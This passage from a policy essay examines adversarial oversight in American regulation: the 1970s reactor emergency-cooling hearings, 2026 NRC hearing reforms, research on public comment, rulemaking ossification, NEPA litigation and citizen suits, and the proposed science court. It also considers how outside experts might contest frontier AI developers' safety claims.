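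P. L. Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist whose experiments the AEC had stopped, had submitted bland written testimony. In person he criticised the criteria sharply and said that many colleagues shared his concerns. Asked to back this up, he read out 28 names. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the AEC's contractor in Idaho, testified that AEC officials censored his laboratory's reports, partly to avoid having to answer public inquiries. Rosen lost his post as branch chief in January 1972, and Haire lost his after testifying, although officials denied that this was a reprisal. (The NRC now has a formal procedure for staff dissent.)

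The AEC's regulatory staff described a more generous process in their *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973). They pointed out that they had released drafts and privileged memos, and had presented twelve witnesses from Oak Ridge and the Idaho contractor, some of whom disagreed with the staff. By April 1973 the hearing had taken 122 days, including more than 50 for the intervenors' questions. The transcript exceeded 22,000 pages, and the parties had received over 50,000 pages of documents. This was unusually open for a government agency, but the most important memos came out only after the intervenors threatened to sue.

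The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews reactor safety for the regulator, did not take the witness stand. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), the committee insisted that the public should receive its advice only in written consensus reports. It later answered written questions and said that, with appropriate use of the interim criteria, reactors could operate without undue risk. Yet Hanauer admitted under cross-examination that the three members who knew most about core cooling had expressed concerns about the criteria, which a reader of the consensus reports might never have learned.

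On 28 December 1973 the commissioners adopted essentially what their staff had proposed. The temperature limit fell from 2,300°F to 2,200°F (1,204°C), because experiments had shown that cladding becomes brittle at high temperatures. A new limit capped oxidation at 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness. Companies also had to include swelling and rupture of the rods in their calculations. Three of the four manufacturers had wanted criteria weaker than the interim ones. Kendall dismissed the changes as largely cosmetic, since nobody had yet shown by experiment that the cooling systems would work.

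Later, larger experiments in Idaho from the late 1970s suggested that emergency cooling worked better than the official models predicted, and in 1988 the NRC allowed more realistic calculations while keeping the 2,200°F limit. The intervenors were right that the AEC lacked evidence, but probably too pessimistic about the equipment. The AEC had also excluded from the hearing questions about how an accident might begin and how likely it was, reasoning that the criteria assumed one had already happened. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, which a lower temperature limit would not have prevented.

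The intervenors won a better rule but could not stop the AEC from licensing reactors under the old one in the meantime. In autumn 1972, with the hearing still in progress, the AEC told its local boards to disregard the cooling issue and proceed with 17 new plants. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld Pilgrim's licence, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1974). A year later the court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power, according to *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) in the same publication.

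People who want to reopen the question now have to petition for a new rule. Mark Leyse did so in a case that began in 2009, arguing that experiments showed parts of the cooling rules were not cautious enough. After a delay of more than a decade that cost the industry nothing, the NRC denied his two petitions in January 2021, in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature* (2021).

### How much delay the hearings caused

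Critics of contested hearings often cite Shoreham, on Long Island. In the mid-1960s the Long Island Lighting Company planned to build a reactor there for about $70 million and open it by 1973. Hearings on the construction permit began in 1970, and the Atomic Energy Commission issued the permit in April 1973. Some of the opposition was unfocused. The adjudicators rejected one claim about quality checks because the intervenors had cited 229 pages of cross-examination without saying which part supported it.

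Those hearings account for at most two and a half years, and LILCO then took more than a decade to finish the plant. The company had already enlarged the design from 540 to 820 megawatts. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 and the accident at Three Mile Island led to new safety requirements and more redesign. In 1983 a crankshaft in one of Shoreham's emergency generators broke during testing. New York's utility regulators decided in 1985 that LILCO's mismanagement had caused about $1.4 billion of the cost.

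A local government's refusal to cooperate finally stopped the Shoreham plant. In February 1983, Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate residents safely and refused to take part in an emergency plan, and the state governor supported it. LILCO agreed to close the plant in 1989, after spending well over $5 billion, and never ran it commercially, although the NRC granted a full-power licence that April.

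The cost of the dispute itself is easier to see at Seabrook, in New Hampshire. In the early 1970s the owners expected to build two reactors for about $1 billion. They abandoned one and finished the other in 1986, but waited until March 1990 for a full-power licence, largely because Massachusetts refused to help plan the evacuation of its nearby towns and beaches. If a finished plant cost $5 billion and was financed at 10 per cent a year, each idle year would cost its owners another $500 million. Seabrook's main owner went bankrupt in January 1988. Even so, most of the cost overrun had occurred before the plant was finished.

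Studies of construction costs point mainly to causes other than hearings. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), Charles Komanoff found that the real cost of building American reactors rose by 142 per cent between 1971 and 1978. He attributed most of the increase to safety standards that regulators tightened as the number of reactors grew. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that "soft" costs, such as supervising labour, made up over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Utilities also postponed plants when interest rates rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than they had forecast. None of this evidence isolates the share of costs due to hearings, and it may be impossible to separate cleanly, because hearings produced some of the tighter standards, such as the core cooling criteria.

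Nuclear projects can run far over schedule and budget for reasons other than hearings, as the Vogtle plant in Georgia shows. In February 2012 the NRC gave the plant's owners permission both to build and to operate two new reactors. The owners expected the reactors to open in 2016 and 2017 and to cost about $14 billion. They opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion, after unfinished designs, faulty components and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, which designed the reactors.

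### Tighter rules and new deadlines

Regulators have narrowed the hearings several times. Before 1989, opponents could often get into a hearing with a reasonably specific claim and look for evidence afterwards. That year the NRC began to require facts or expert opinion from the start. Its *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) replaced trial-style procedures with informal ones in most cases. A federal appeals court upheld the change the same year, partly because the NRC assured it that boards would still allow cross-examination when it was needed for a full account of the facts. In practice, an intervenor's lawyer today would rarely get to question an official as Cherry questioned Hanauer.

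The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law to speed up nuclear licensing, requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to complete hearings on certain reactor applications within two years of accepting them for review. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 is stricter, calling for a final decision within 18 months on a new reactor and within a year on an existing reactor's continued operation. Past adjudications ran well beyond such deadlines, according to the NRC's *NRC Proposes Significantly Restructured Hearing Timeline to Minimize Delays* (2026).

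The NRC's new hearing rule applies to proceedings announced from 3 December 2026. It creates three tracks for applications of different complexity, which National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes in detail. The NRC expects hearings on the simplest applications to finish in under six months, and hearings on the other two tracks in about 11 to 13.5 months. A hearing will start as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention, rather than after the NRC's staff complete their technical review. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) quotes the agency's general counsel, Matt Pociask, as saying that a contested hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent", meaning the step that determines how long the whole process takes.

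According to staff estimates in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares details on proposed rules to streamline hearing timelines*, the March 2026 proposal would shorten the initial dispute over contentions from five and a half months to four or less, and the evidentiary hearing from nine months to four or five. It would also eliminate an intermediate phase of a year or more. That phase was mostly spent waiting for a staff review that the licence needed in any case, so an applicant would gain mainly because the hearing would no longer follow the review. The NRC estimated total savings of $51.7 million over five years for the public, industry and government together, less than 1 per cent of what LILCO spent on Shoreham.

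Starting early puts opponents at a disadvantage because they will have to argue before they can read the staff's finished safety evaluation. They can add contentions later, but any that raise new issues after a scheduled completion date must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record. The NRC also abolished the file of documents that its staff used to compile for each hearing. But it dropped plans to restrict representation by non-lawyers and to make opponents argue the merits before a board had admitted their contentions. Even Pillsbury (2026), a law firm that has a long nuclear practice and supports faster hearings, had warned that some of the proposed changes could be counterproductive.

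Review inside the system is weakening too. Under a rule published on 17 November 2026, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would no longer review licence renewals automatically or assess the NRC's safety research every three years. It would also lose its right to a response within 90 days when it recommends a new regulation. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The same committee had urged the AEC from 1966 to test emergency cooling realistically. The NRC's staff is shrinking as well, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most experienced.

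States have objected to several of the accompanying changes. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Oregon's energy department and New York's energy research authority were among the critics of an October 2026 rule that lets applicants reuse data from government reactor projects. Opponents feared that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, and the NRC replied that it would still review every application itself. On 9 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, joined two multistate letters against other NRC rulemakings, neither of which is the one on hearings. One concerns radioactive by-product materials and the other the construction, operation and decommissioning of reactors. Bonta's office argues in *Attorney General Bonta Confronts Trump Administration's Continued Attempts to Prioritize Industry*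 (2026) that the NRC is reducing oversight without a sound rationale.

### What carries over to AI developers

Ford and Kendall admitted that the AEC's engineers knew more about reactors than they did. But they only needed to find the weak points in the AEC's case, and people who knew those weak points were willing to talk to them. Outside experts could examine a frontier developer's safety claims in the same way, by asking which assumptions the claims depend on and who inside the company doubts them. They would need internal documents and a chance to question individual researchers, since the official testimony had revealed neither Lauben's doubts nor Rittenhouse's. The researchers would also need better protection than Rosen and Haire had.

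Access would be harder to arrange for AI than it was for reactors in 1972. The government had declassified its civilian reactor programme years earlier, whereas AI developers treat much of their testing and training as trade secrets. Publishing the details of a test for biological weapons risk could also be dangerous. A closed hearing before experts with security clearances would solve part of this problem, but it would shut out the press, whose coverage gave the intervenors of 1972 much of their influence.

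A more basic difference is that the United States does not license frontier models. A utility needs the NRC's permission to run a reactor, so opponents can contest the application and the regulator can refuse it. An AI developer can release a model while critics are still gathering evidence. Congress could create a licence, but it would have to decide who could challenge one, and how quickly.

The speed of AI development makes hearings on individual models unattractive. Eleven months is short compared with the decades a reactor operates, but a developer may replace its leading model more than once in that time. A hearing on a general rule, like the one on core cooling, would be more useful. Opposing experts could argue about whether a common type of test shows that a model cannot help someone build a weapon, and the decision could apply to many later models. The decision would need revision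 far more often than the 2,200°F limit, which has lasted since 1973, because a new model may be able to recognise a test that its predecessor could not. AI experts also have no agreed physical measure of danger like the temperature at which cladding fails.

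## What studies of public comment, citizen suits and environmental litigation found

There have been few nuclear hearings, and either side can find one that supports its argument. There are more cases to study for other kinds of challenge, because American agencies publish their draft rules, the comments they receive and their final rules, and courts publish their judgments. Researchers have used these records to study who takes part, how often they get what they want, and how long the process takes.

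### Who comments, and who gets changes

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) tested whether public comment on draft federal rules, which formally treats all commenters alike, does so in practice. It compared what commenters wanted with what the final rules contained, using almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. It found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that they had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments.

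These were mostly obscure rules, so the result may not hold for rules that get news coverage. The method also can't distinguish changes an agency made under pressure from changes it made because a comment persuaded it. Some comments should persuade the agency, such as one from a company pointing out that a rule requires a valve nobody makes.

In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied 90 rules in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited toxic air pollution from particular industries, such as boat builders and coke ovens. They used the agency's files to count its contacts with outsiders, starting from each rule's earliest drafts. Before the EPA published a proposal, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with it per rule, including meetings, calls and letters. The EPA's formal requests for information led to another 86 exchanges. State regulators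 averaged nine contacts and public-interest groups 0.7. Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism depends on an informed third party in such negotiations, but public-interest groups had little part in these.

After the EPA published its proposals, industry commented on every one and sent 81 per cent of all comments. Public-interest groups commented on fewer than half of the proposals and sent 4 per cent. (In the Yackees' sample, business sent 57 per cent and public-interest groups 6 per cent.) The EPA made about 13 significant changes per rule in response to comments, and 83 per cent of these weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

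The evidence on contacts is better than the evidence on influence. Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry caused any weakening of a rule, they couldn't tell large changes from small ones, and their student coders often disagreed about which changes favoured the public-interest side. The EPA may also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted so that it had something to concede. These counts also leave out public-interest groups' allies among state regulators, who mostly argued for more protection when they took a clear position.

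Industry's advantage seems to come more from expertise than from corruption. The EPA had to base its limits on the best-performing plants, which the companies ran. One official said that without early meetings the agency would write ridiculous rules "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". A regulator of frontier AI would probably depend on companies even more, since few people outside the developers have trained a frontier model.

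Public-interest groups had put their effort into getting rules started. The EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court orders, after suits over missed statutory deadlines. Environmental groups bring nearly all such suits, which are cheap and easy to win because the only questions are whether the law set a deadline and whether the agency missed it. But Wagner and colleagues suspect that these suits can backfire, since an agency in a hurry relies more on the companies for information.

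Major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 rules. Public-interest groups averaged almost ten comments on each of those and fewer than 1.5 on each of the others. Frontier AI gets far more press than subjects such as coke ovens, so more groups would probably take part in rulemaking on it. However, most of the coverage came after the comment period had closed, so the groups may have attracted the press rather than the reverse.

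Companies get another chance to influence a rule when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews it. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 such rules and found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups did. Large numbers of supporters do not seem to make up for this, since *Policy Influence* (Judge-Lord) found little evidence that public pressure campaigns make lobbying more successful.

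### Whether procedure freezes rulemaking

Other scholars worry that these procedures stop agencies from making rules at all. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking had "ossified" because judges had begun to take a "hard look" at agencies' reasoning, and presidents and Congress kept requiring more analyses. An agency that expected a lawsuit would spend years trying to make a rule that would survive in court, or give up and regulate in some other way.

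Most of the evidence came from case studies. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst described how the federal car safety agency turned from writing safety standards to ordering recalls after defeats in court. The EPA worked for ten years on a rule banning most uses of asbestos and issued it in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out most of it in 1991. The agency did not issue another asbestos ban until 2024, after Congress had changed the law.

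Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked whether such cases were typical. They collected every rule the Department of the Interior proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990, a total of 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules. If McGarity was right, the department should have proposed fewer rules after the mid-1970s, abandoned more of them and taken longer over the rest. It did take longer, but its output rose by more than half and it abandoned hardly any more proposals than before.

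| Interior Department rules | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Share of completed rules final within 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| Share of completed rules final within a year | about 90% | about 65% |

Only 17 rules took five years or more. Yackee and Yackee also suggest that the extra time may have had some benefit. The National Park Service's average final rule grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency began to answer comments. In 1959 it could respond to them by saying only that it had considered all relevant matters. Longer rules don't guarantee better decisions, but the 1959 notice contained none of the reasons that Pettit thinks challengers need.

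Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that this test leaves out the time before a rule is proposed. The air-toxics rules took an average of about four years before the proposal and only 1.5 years after it. He applied that ratio to the Interior Department and estimated that most of its rules took six to eight years in total. This estimate is doubtful, because simple rules, such as one about signs in a park, do not need four years of engineering studies.

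Pierce's other objections are better. He says courts had begun their hard look before 1975, so the Yackees' "before" period already included some of the supposed cause. Their average also combines routine rules with important ones. Pierce says ossification affects only controversial, high-stakes rules, which he thinks are roughly the hundred or so a year that the White House classes as economically significant. He admits that nobody had systematically measured how long these rules take, so the evidence for his side was also thin.

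Broader tests have mostly gone against the thesis. Yackee and Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints might even speed rules up, although the effect could fade or reverse for older proposals. According to a review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, a study of 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back found that judicial review did not significantly impede the agencies' policy goals. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), also by Yackee and Yackee, surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and concluded that these agencies issue many rules and do so quickly, though the leaders had some reason to describe their own agencies as productive.

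None of these studies can observe rules that agencies were deterred from proposing. Together they make it unlikely that procedure stalls rulemaking in general, but they don't rule out that it can delay a few very important rules for a decade. Rules for frontier AI would probably be among those few, because they are technical and their opponents can afford as many lawyers as they need.

### Lawsuits over environmental reviews

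The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. The largest projects need a full environmental impact statement, smaller ones need a shorter assessment, and routine ones need neither. The act does not forbid harmful projects. Opponents who think a study is inadequate can sue, and if they win, the court usually sends the agency back to do more work.

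The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that wants faster permits, has published the most widely cited figures. Its *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) covers 387 appeals between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80 per cent of them, and an average of 4.2 years passed between publication of the environmental study and the end of the appeal. The institute concludes that the suits work overwhelmingly as a form of delay. But the 4.2 years don't measure how much time the suits added, because they include the time before anyone sued, and a suit does not halt a project unless a court orders it or the developer or its lenders decide to wait.

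The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* (2025) extends the institute's earlier count to trial courts and draws on more than 1,400 cases. The median time in litigation was one year and seven months, and 7 per cent of projects spent more than six years in litigation. Judges found a legal flaw and ordered a remedy in 26 per cent of rulings.

Legal Planet, a blog by environmental law scholars at the University of California, has criticized both reports. Its post *Collecting useful data on NEPA* dismisses much of the 2024 report as useless because of fundamental flaws. *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025), also on Legal Planet, objects that the later report leaves out suits that settled or produced no reported decision. Those suits may have ended sooner, so the report's durations may be too long. The report also doesn't count the projects that opponents could have challenged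 but didn't, so it cannot show how common litigation is.

Estimates of how often opponents litigate NEPA decisions differ enormously. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) examined 1,499 federal court opinions and found that opponents litigated only one decision in 450. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson studied 355 large energy and transport projects that had completed full impact statements between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28 per cent of these projects in court, including nearly two-thirds of the solar projects. In a passage quoted in *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023), Bennon and Wilson call the usual calculation "underwhelming" as a guide to infrastructure, because it divides about a hundred suits a year by tens of thousands of mostly minor decisions. Both estimates can be right, since they cover different sets of decisions. Frontier developers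 release only a small number of prominent models each year, so if outsiders could challenge those releases, Bennon and Wilson's rate would be the better guide.

The 80 per cent win rate may mean that most of the suits are weak, but it could also occur if the threat of a suit made agencies careful. Suppose agencies make 1,000 decisions and would get 300 badly wrong if nobody could sue. If the threat changes nothing, opponents might challenge 100 decisions, 20 of them bad. If the threat leads agencies to fix 250 bad decisions in advance, opponents might still challenge 100, again with 20 of them bad. Provided the courts judge correctly, agencies win 80 per cent of the cases in both situations, but the right to sue has corrected 20 decisions in the first and 270 in the second.

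Ruple and Race offer a little evidence for deterrence. Opponents were less likely to challenge an impact statement when the agency had spent longer on it. The extra time may have improved the project, or it may only have made the document harder to attack. Between 2010 and 2018, final impact statements averaged more than 600 pages and took agencies about four and a half years to complete, and some of that work was presumably padding.

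The win rate also depends on the judge. Adelman and Glicksman studied fifteen years of NEPA suits and found that judges' party affiliation mattered most when the law's environmental goals conflicted with the politics of the president in office. An agency could therefore win more often after an election even if its studies were no better.

The effect of even a single lawsuit can be hard to judge. In 2012 the US Forest Service finished its paperwork for the Smokey Project, a plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of forest in California to reduce the risk of wildfire. An environmental group sued in September 2013 to protect the northern spotted owl. In February 2017 a judge found that the agency had not studied the owl's habitat properly, and halted the project. The agency supplied the missing analysis, the judge lifted the order in March 2018, and an appeals court ruled for the agency in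 June 2019. In 2020, before substantial work had begun, the largest fire in California's recorded history burned over the whole site.

The Breakthrough Institute argues that the suit probably harmed the owl more than the thinning would have, although it concedes that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to the fire. The case would count as a win for the agency in a tally of appeals, even though the group had been right about the original study. The judge took three and a half years to rule that the group was right, and a quicker ruling could have led to a corrected study and still left time for the thinning.

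The Supreme Court's decision in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County on 29 May 2025 made NEPA suits much harder to win. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court rejected the statement because the board had not fully examined the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. All eight participating justices voted to reverse. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much to study. He added that a flaw in the study does not automatically cancel an approval if there is no reason to think the agency would have decided differently without the flaw.

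Agencies will probably win even more often now because the legal test is easier, not because their studies are better or the suits weaker. Researchers may try to learn about deterrence by comparing the studies agencies wrote before and after the decision. But Congress capped the length of impact statements in 2023 and the White House withdrew the government-wide NEPA regulations in 2025, so it will be hard to tell which change had which effect.

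### Citizen suits and public enforcement

NEPA plaintiffs sue the agency, but in a citizen suit, private persons enforce a public law by suing the company that broke it, as the NAACP is trying to do over xAI's gas turbines. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, the usual model, a group whose members use a polluted river can sue a factory that exceeds its permit, after giving the factory and the regulators 60 days' notice. The suit cannot go ahead if a regulator is already diligently prosecuting the violation. Any fine goes to the Treasury, not to the plaintiffs, but a court can make the polluter pay their legal costs.

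Citizen suits might lead regulators to leave enforcement to private groups, or the notice of a suit might embarrass them into acting. *Private Citizen Suits and Public Enforcement* (2010), by Christian Langpap and Jay Shimshack, found that private suits under the Clean Water Act crowded out public monitoring but not public sanctions. Regulators seem to have let private groups do some of the monitoring while continuing to punish violations themselves. This is hard to establish because groups also tend to sue where regulators are lax, and a study has to separate that tendency from any effect of the suits.

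Losing inspectors could matter more than it appears from the numbers. Factories must measure and report their own discharges, and private groups build most of their cases on these public reports. Unlike private groups, inspectors can normally enter a factory to check whether its reports are true. Frontier AI developers do not publish anything like a monthly record of permit violations, so a citizen suit against one would start with much weaker evidence.

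A company can also arrange its own prosecution. In 1992 environmental groups notified Laidlaw, which ran a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina, that they would sue over its mercury discharges. Laidlaw's lawyer asked the state to sue first, then drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The state settled for $100,000 on the last day before the groups could file. A federal judge ruled that the state had not prosecuted diligently and let the groups' suit continue. A researcher counting cases might record the state's action as public enforcement prompted by a private threat, which would be accurate but would omit Laidlaw's role in arranging it.

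### Adversarial legalism

The political scientist Robert Kagan thinks the United States relies too much on making and enforcing policy through lawyer-driven dispute, which he calls "adversarial legalism" in his 2001 book *Adversarial Legalism*. The parties choose the issues, gather the evidence and argue under formal legal rules, while the judge mostly responds to what they present. A traditional European bureaucracy also follows formal rules, but its officials run the process. Mediation leaves the parties in charge but has few formal rules. Kagan argues that the American combination of party control and formal rules makes decisions costly to reach and hard to predict.

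Kagan's best-known example is Oakland harbour in California. By the 1980s the port needed deeper channels for a new generation of container ships, and Congress authorised the dredging in 1986. The dispute was over where to put the dredged mud, some of it contaminated. Fishermen sued to stop the port from dumping it in the ocean off Half Moon Bay, and other opponents fought plans to put it in San Francisco Bay or on levees further inland. Several agencies also had a say under different laws. The port did not finish the deepening until the mid-1990s, and in the meantime large ships had to arrive partly loaded or wait for high tide. Kagan objects that the courts and agencies examined one site at a time, and nobody had the authority to compare all the sites and choose the least bad.

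Kagan also relies on comparisons with other countries, because one bad case doesn't show that the whole system performs badly. In *Regulatory Encounters* (2000), he and Lee Axelrad collected studies of multinational companies that ran similar operations in the United States and abroad. The companies generally found American regulation more legalistic and more expensive, usually without a matching gain in protection. Steven Kelman had earlier found that workplace safety rules were similarly protective in Sweden, where they were negotiated, and in the United States, where they were fought over in hearings and courts.

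This is good evidence that a country can protect people with fewer lawsuits, but weaker evidence that the United States could do so by removing them, since Sweden also had strong unions and a civil service that employers and workers trusted. Sean Farhang argues in *The Litigation State* (2010) that Congress deliberately encourages private suits when it does not trust the president to enforce a law, so removing the suits might leave the law unenforced.

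Kagan accepts that adversarial legalism has given Americans some things they value. Black plaintiffs used it against segregation when legislatures would not act, and prisoners used it against brutal conditions. Daniel Kelemen's *Eurolegalism* (2011) adds that the European Union has been moving toward adversarial legalism, because it has few officials and needs private parties to enforce its rules in court. The EU's AI Office may come under similar pressure to rely on private enforcement, since it has a small staff and must supervise some very large companies.

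### Selection, deterrence and cost

Court judgments are an unrepresentative sample of disputes. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in 1984 that the two sides usually settle if both can see who will win, so judges decide mainly the doubtful cases. Wagner, in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* (2012), found that courts had reviewed only 8 per cent of the 90 air-toxics rules, so their judgments reveal little about the other 92 per cent. Bennon and Wilson avoided this problem by starting from a full list of decisions, but such a list still omits any project that a company dropped for fear of a lawsuit.

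Deterrence is easier to measure when the law produces regular data on behaviour. A 2005 study by Shimshack and Michael Ward used monthly water pollution reports from American pulp and paper mills. It found that after a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the benefit therefore came from mills that had not been fined, and a count of penalties would have missed it. Researchers cannot repeat this for NEPA because they have no agreed measure of how good an agency's decision was. The same problem would arise with an AI developer's decision to release a model.

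Most of the litigation studies report how long cases last, not what the delay costs. A two-year delay costs far more when a finished plant stands idle, as at Seabrook, than when a project is still waiting for funding. Delay can also be worth money to whoever brings the case. Wagner and colleagues quote a 1991 calculation by Sidney Shapiro and McGarity, based on a finding that court challenges delayed workplace safety standards by an average of two years. In the example, a trade association could save its members $320,000 by postponing compliance costs, so it would gain even if it lost the case and paid its lawyers up to $640 an hour. A frontier AI developer would have a far stronger incentive to delay a new rule through litigation if the rule threatened to hold back its leading model.

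## Opposed advocates or a neutral examiner: the science court

A judge who reviews an agency's decision mostly asks whether the agency followed the law, so a lawsuit can end without settling the scientific dispute behind it. In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory near Boston, proposed a separate institution to handle the scientific questions. According to Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, he complained that competing experts made contradictory technical claims that nobody challenged in public. Governments relied instead on committees of scientists, who often met in private and mixed what they knew with what they wanted the government to do.

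Kantrowitz wanted to separate the scientific questions in a decision from the moral and political ones. Scientists who had taken a side would argue the scientific questions before neutral scientists acting as judges, who would publish their conclusions. His proposal became known as the science court.

### How the court would have worked

In 1976 a task force that Kantrowitz chaired, part of a group advising President Gerald Ford, turned the idea into a procedure. The court was meant to help decision-makers when experts disagree about the facts and how to interpret them (Banks, 1980, *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*). A government agency facing such a dispute would choose the issue and appoint an advocate, called a case manager, for each side. The judges would be respected scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the argument but had no stake in the dispute.

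Each case manager would write a list of factual claims and give it to the other. Each claim would have to concern the result of an experiment or observation, including one nobody had yet made. "Cows that graze under this power line will miscarry more often" would qualify, but "farmers should not have to live beside it" would not. Claims the other side accepted would become agreed facts, and a mediator would try to reword the rest until both sides could accept them. Only the claims still in dispute would go to a public hearing, where each side could cross-examine the other under a referee. The judges would then publish what was known and what was not. They would not recommend policy and could not halt a project.

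The exchange of claims may have been the best part of this design, since opposing experts often agree on more than their public statements suggest. In *Contemplating a Science Court*, Garfield gives the example of President Reagan's programme to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. A science court could have judged whether such a defence was technically feasible and left its political and moral merits to others.

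### The Minnesota power line

Minnesota came closest to trying the procedure. In the mid-1970s two electricity co-operatives planned a high-voltage line, more than 400 miles long, from a North Dakota coal plant to the Minneapolis area. Farmers along the route feared for their health and their animals, and resented giving up land to supply power to the cities. Early in 1977 the state's new governor, Rudy Perpich, proposed a science court to examine the line's effects on health and safety.

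The two sides never agreed on terms. *The Science Court on Trial in Minnesota* (1978), by the physicist Barry Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone, describes the dispute. The farmers wanted construction to stop while the court sat, and they wanted it to consider whether anyone needed the line. The co-operatives would accept only the health and safety questions, and they kept building. In January 1978 Perpich sent about 200 state troopers to protect the construction crews. Over the next few years protesters brought down more than a dozen of the line's towers.

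The court needed both sides' consent, and the co-operatives had little reason to make concessions while the line was going up. A finding that the line was safe would not have satisfied the farmers either, because much of their grievance was about land and power. The national effort had stalled by 1978, and nobody ever gave the science court a full trial. In *The Proposed "Science Court"* (1977), the law professor James Martin had to invent a case to show how one would work.

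### Facts, values and authority

Casper had already argued in 1976, in *Technology Policy and Democracy*, that a science court would draw attention to technical questions at the expense of political ones. Whoever chooses the question makes a value judgment, as the quarrel over the scope of the Minnesota hearing showed. Values also affect the answer. A judge has to decide how much evidence is enough to call a power line harmless, which depends partly on whether she thinks it is worse to alarm people needlessly or to reassure them wrongly.

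Kantrowitz accepted that scientists' values influence how they read evidence, and thought this was a reason to have advocates on both sides and judges who had not taken part in the dispute. He also argued that scientists have no special authority on moral questions, so the public needs to know where their expertise ends. His reasoning is a good reply to anyone who prefers a private committee, where the same values influence members out of public view. It does not help with choosing the question, which his design left to a government agency.

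Other critics feared that calling the body a court would give its scientific errors more authority and make them harder to correct. Kantrowitz replied that any finding would stand only until new evidence arrived, and that official committees already had this kind of authority without facing cross-examination. But somebody has to reopen a finding, and officials can be slow to do so. Mark Leyse, for example, waited more than a decade for an answer to his petitions about the reactor cooling rules.

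The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of the sweetener aspartame was a partial test of the worry about authority. The agency had suspended its approval of aspartame in 1975 after scientists questioned its safety. In 1980 it asked three academic scientists to hear the manufacturer, the sweetener's opponents and the agency's own food bureau. The panel concluded that the evidence did not rule out brain tumours and advised against approval. The following year the FDA's new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, read the animal studies differently and approved aspartame. Later reviews by American and European regulators have mostly supported him. The panel's authority did not prevent a correction, although it did prolong a suspension that lasted more than five years.

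### Why opposed advocates might find more

Kantrowitz assumed that a contest between advocates would reveal more of the truth than an inquiry by one neutral expert. Economists have since worked out when this should happen.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, considered people who already have information that a decision-maker can check, so they can withhold it but cannot lie about it. A sophisticated decision-maker may not need competing parties. If she knows that a company has tested its product for some danger and the company withholds the result, she can assume that the result was bad. A company with a mediocre result will then publish it so that she does not assume it was worse.

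This reasoning fails if she does not know that the test exists. Competition between interested parties then helps if their interests are sufficiently opposed, because one party will want to reveal whatever another wants to hide. But Milgrom and Roberts show that competition is not always enough. For example, two manufacturers that use the same defective part may attack each other on everything else but both keep quiet about the part.

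Someone also has to find the information. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked how to pay people to look for it. In their model, a decision-maker can move policy in direction A or the opposite direction B, or keep the status quo. She prefers A if there is evidence only for A, B if there is evidence only for B, and the status quo if there is evidence for both or neither.

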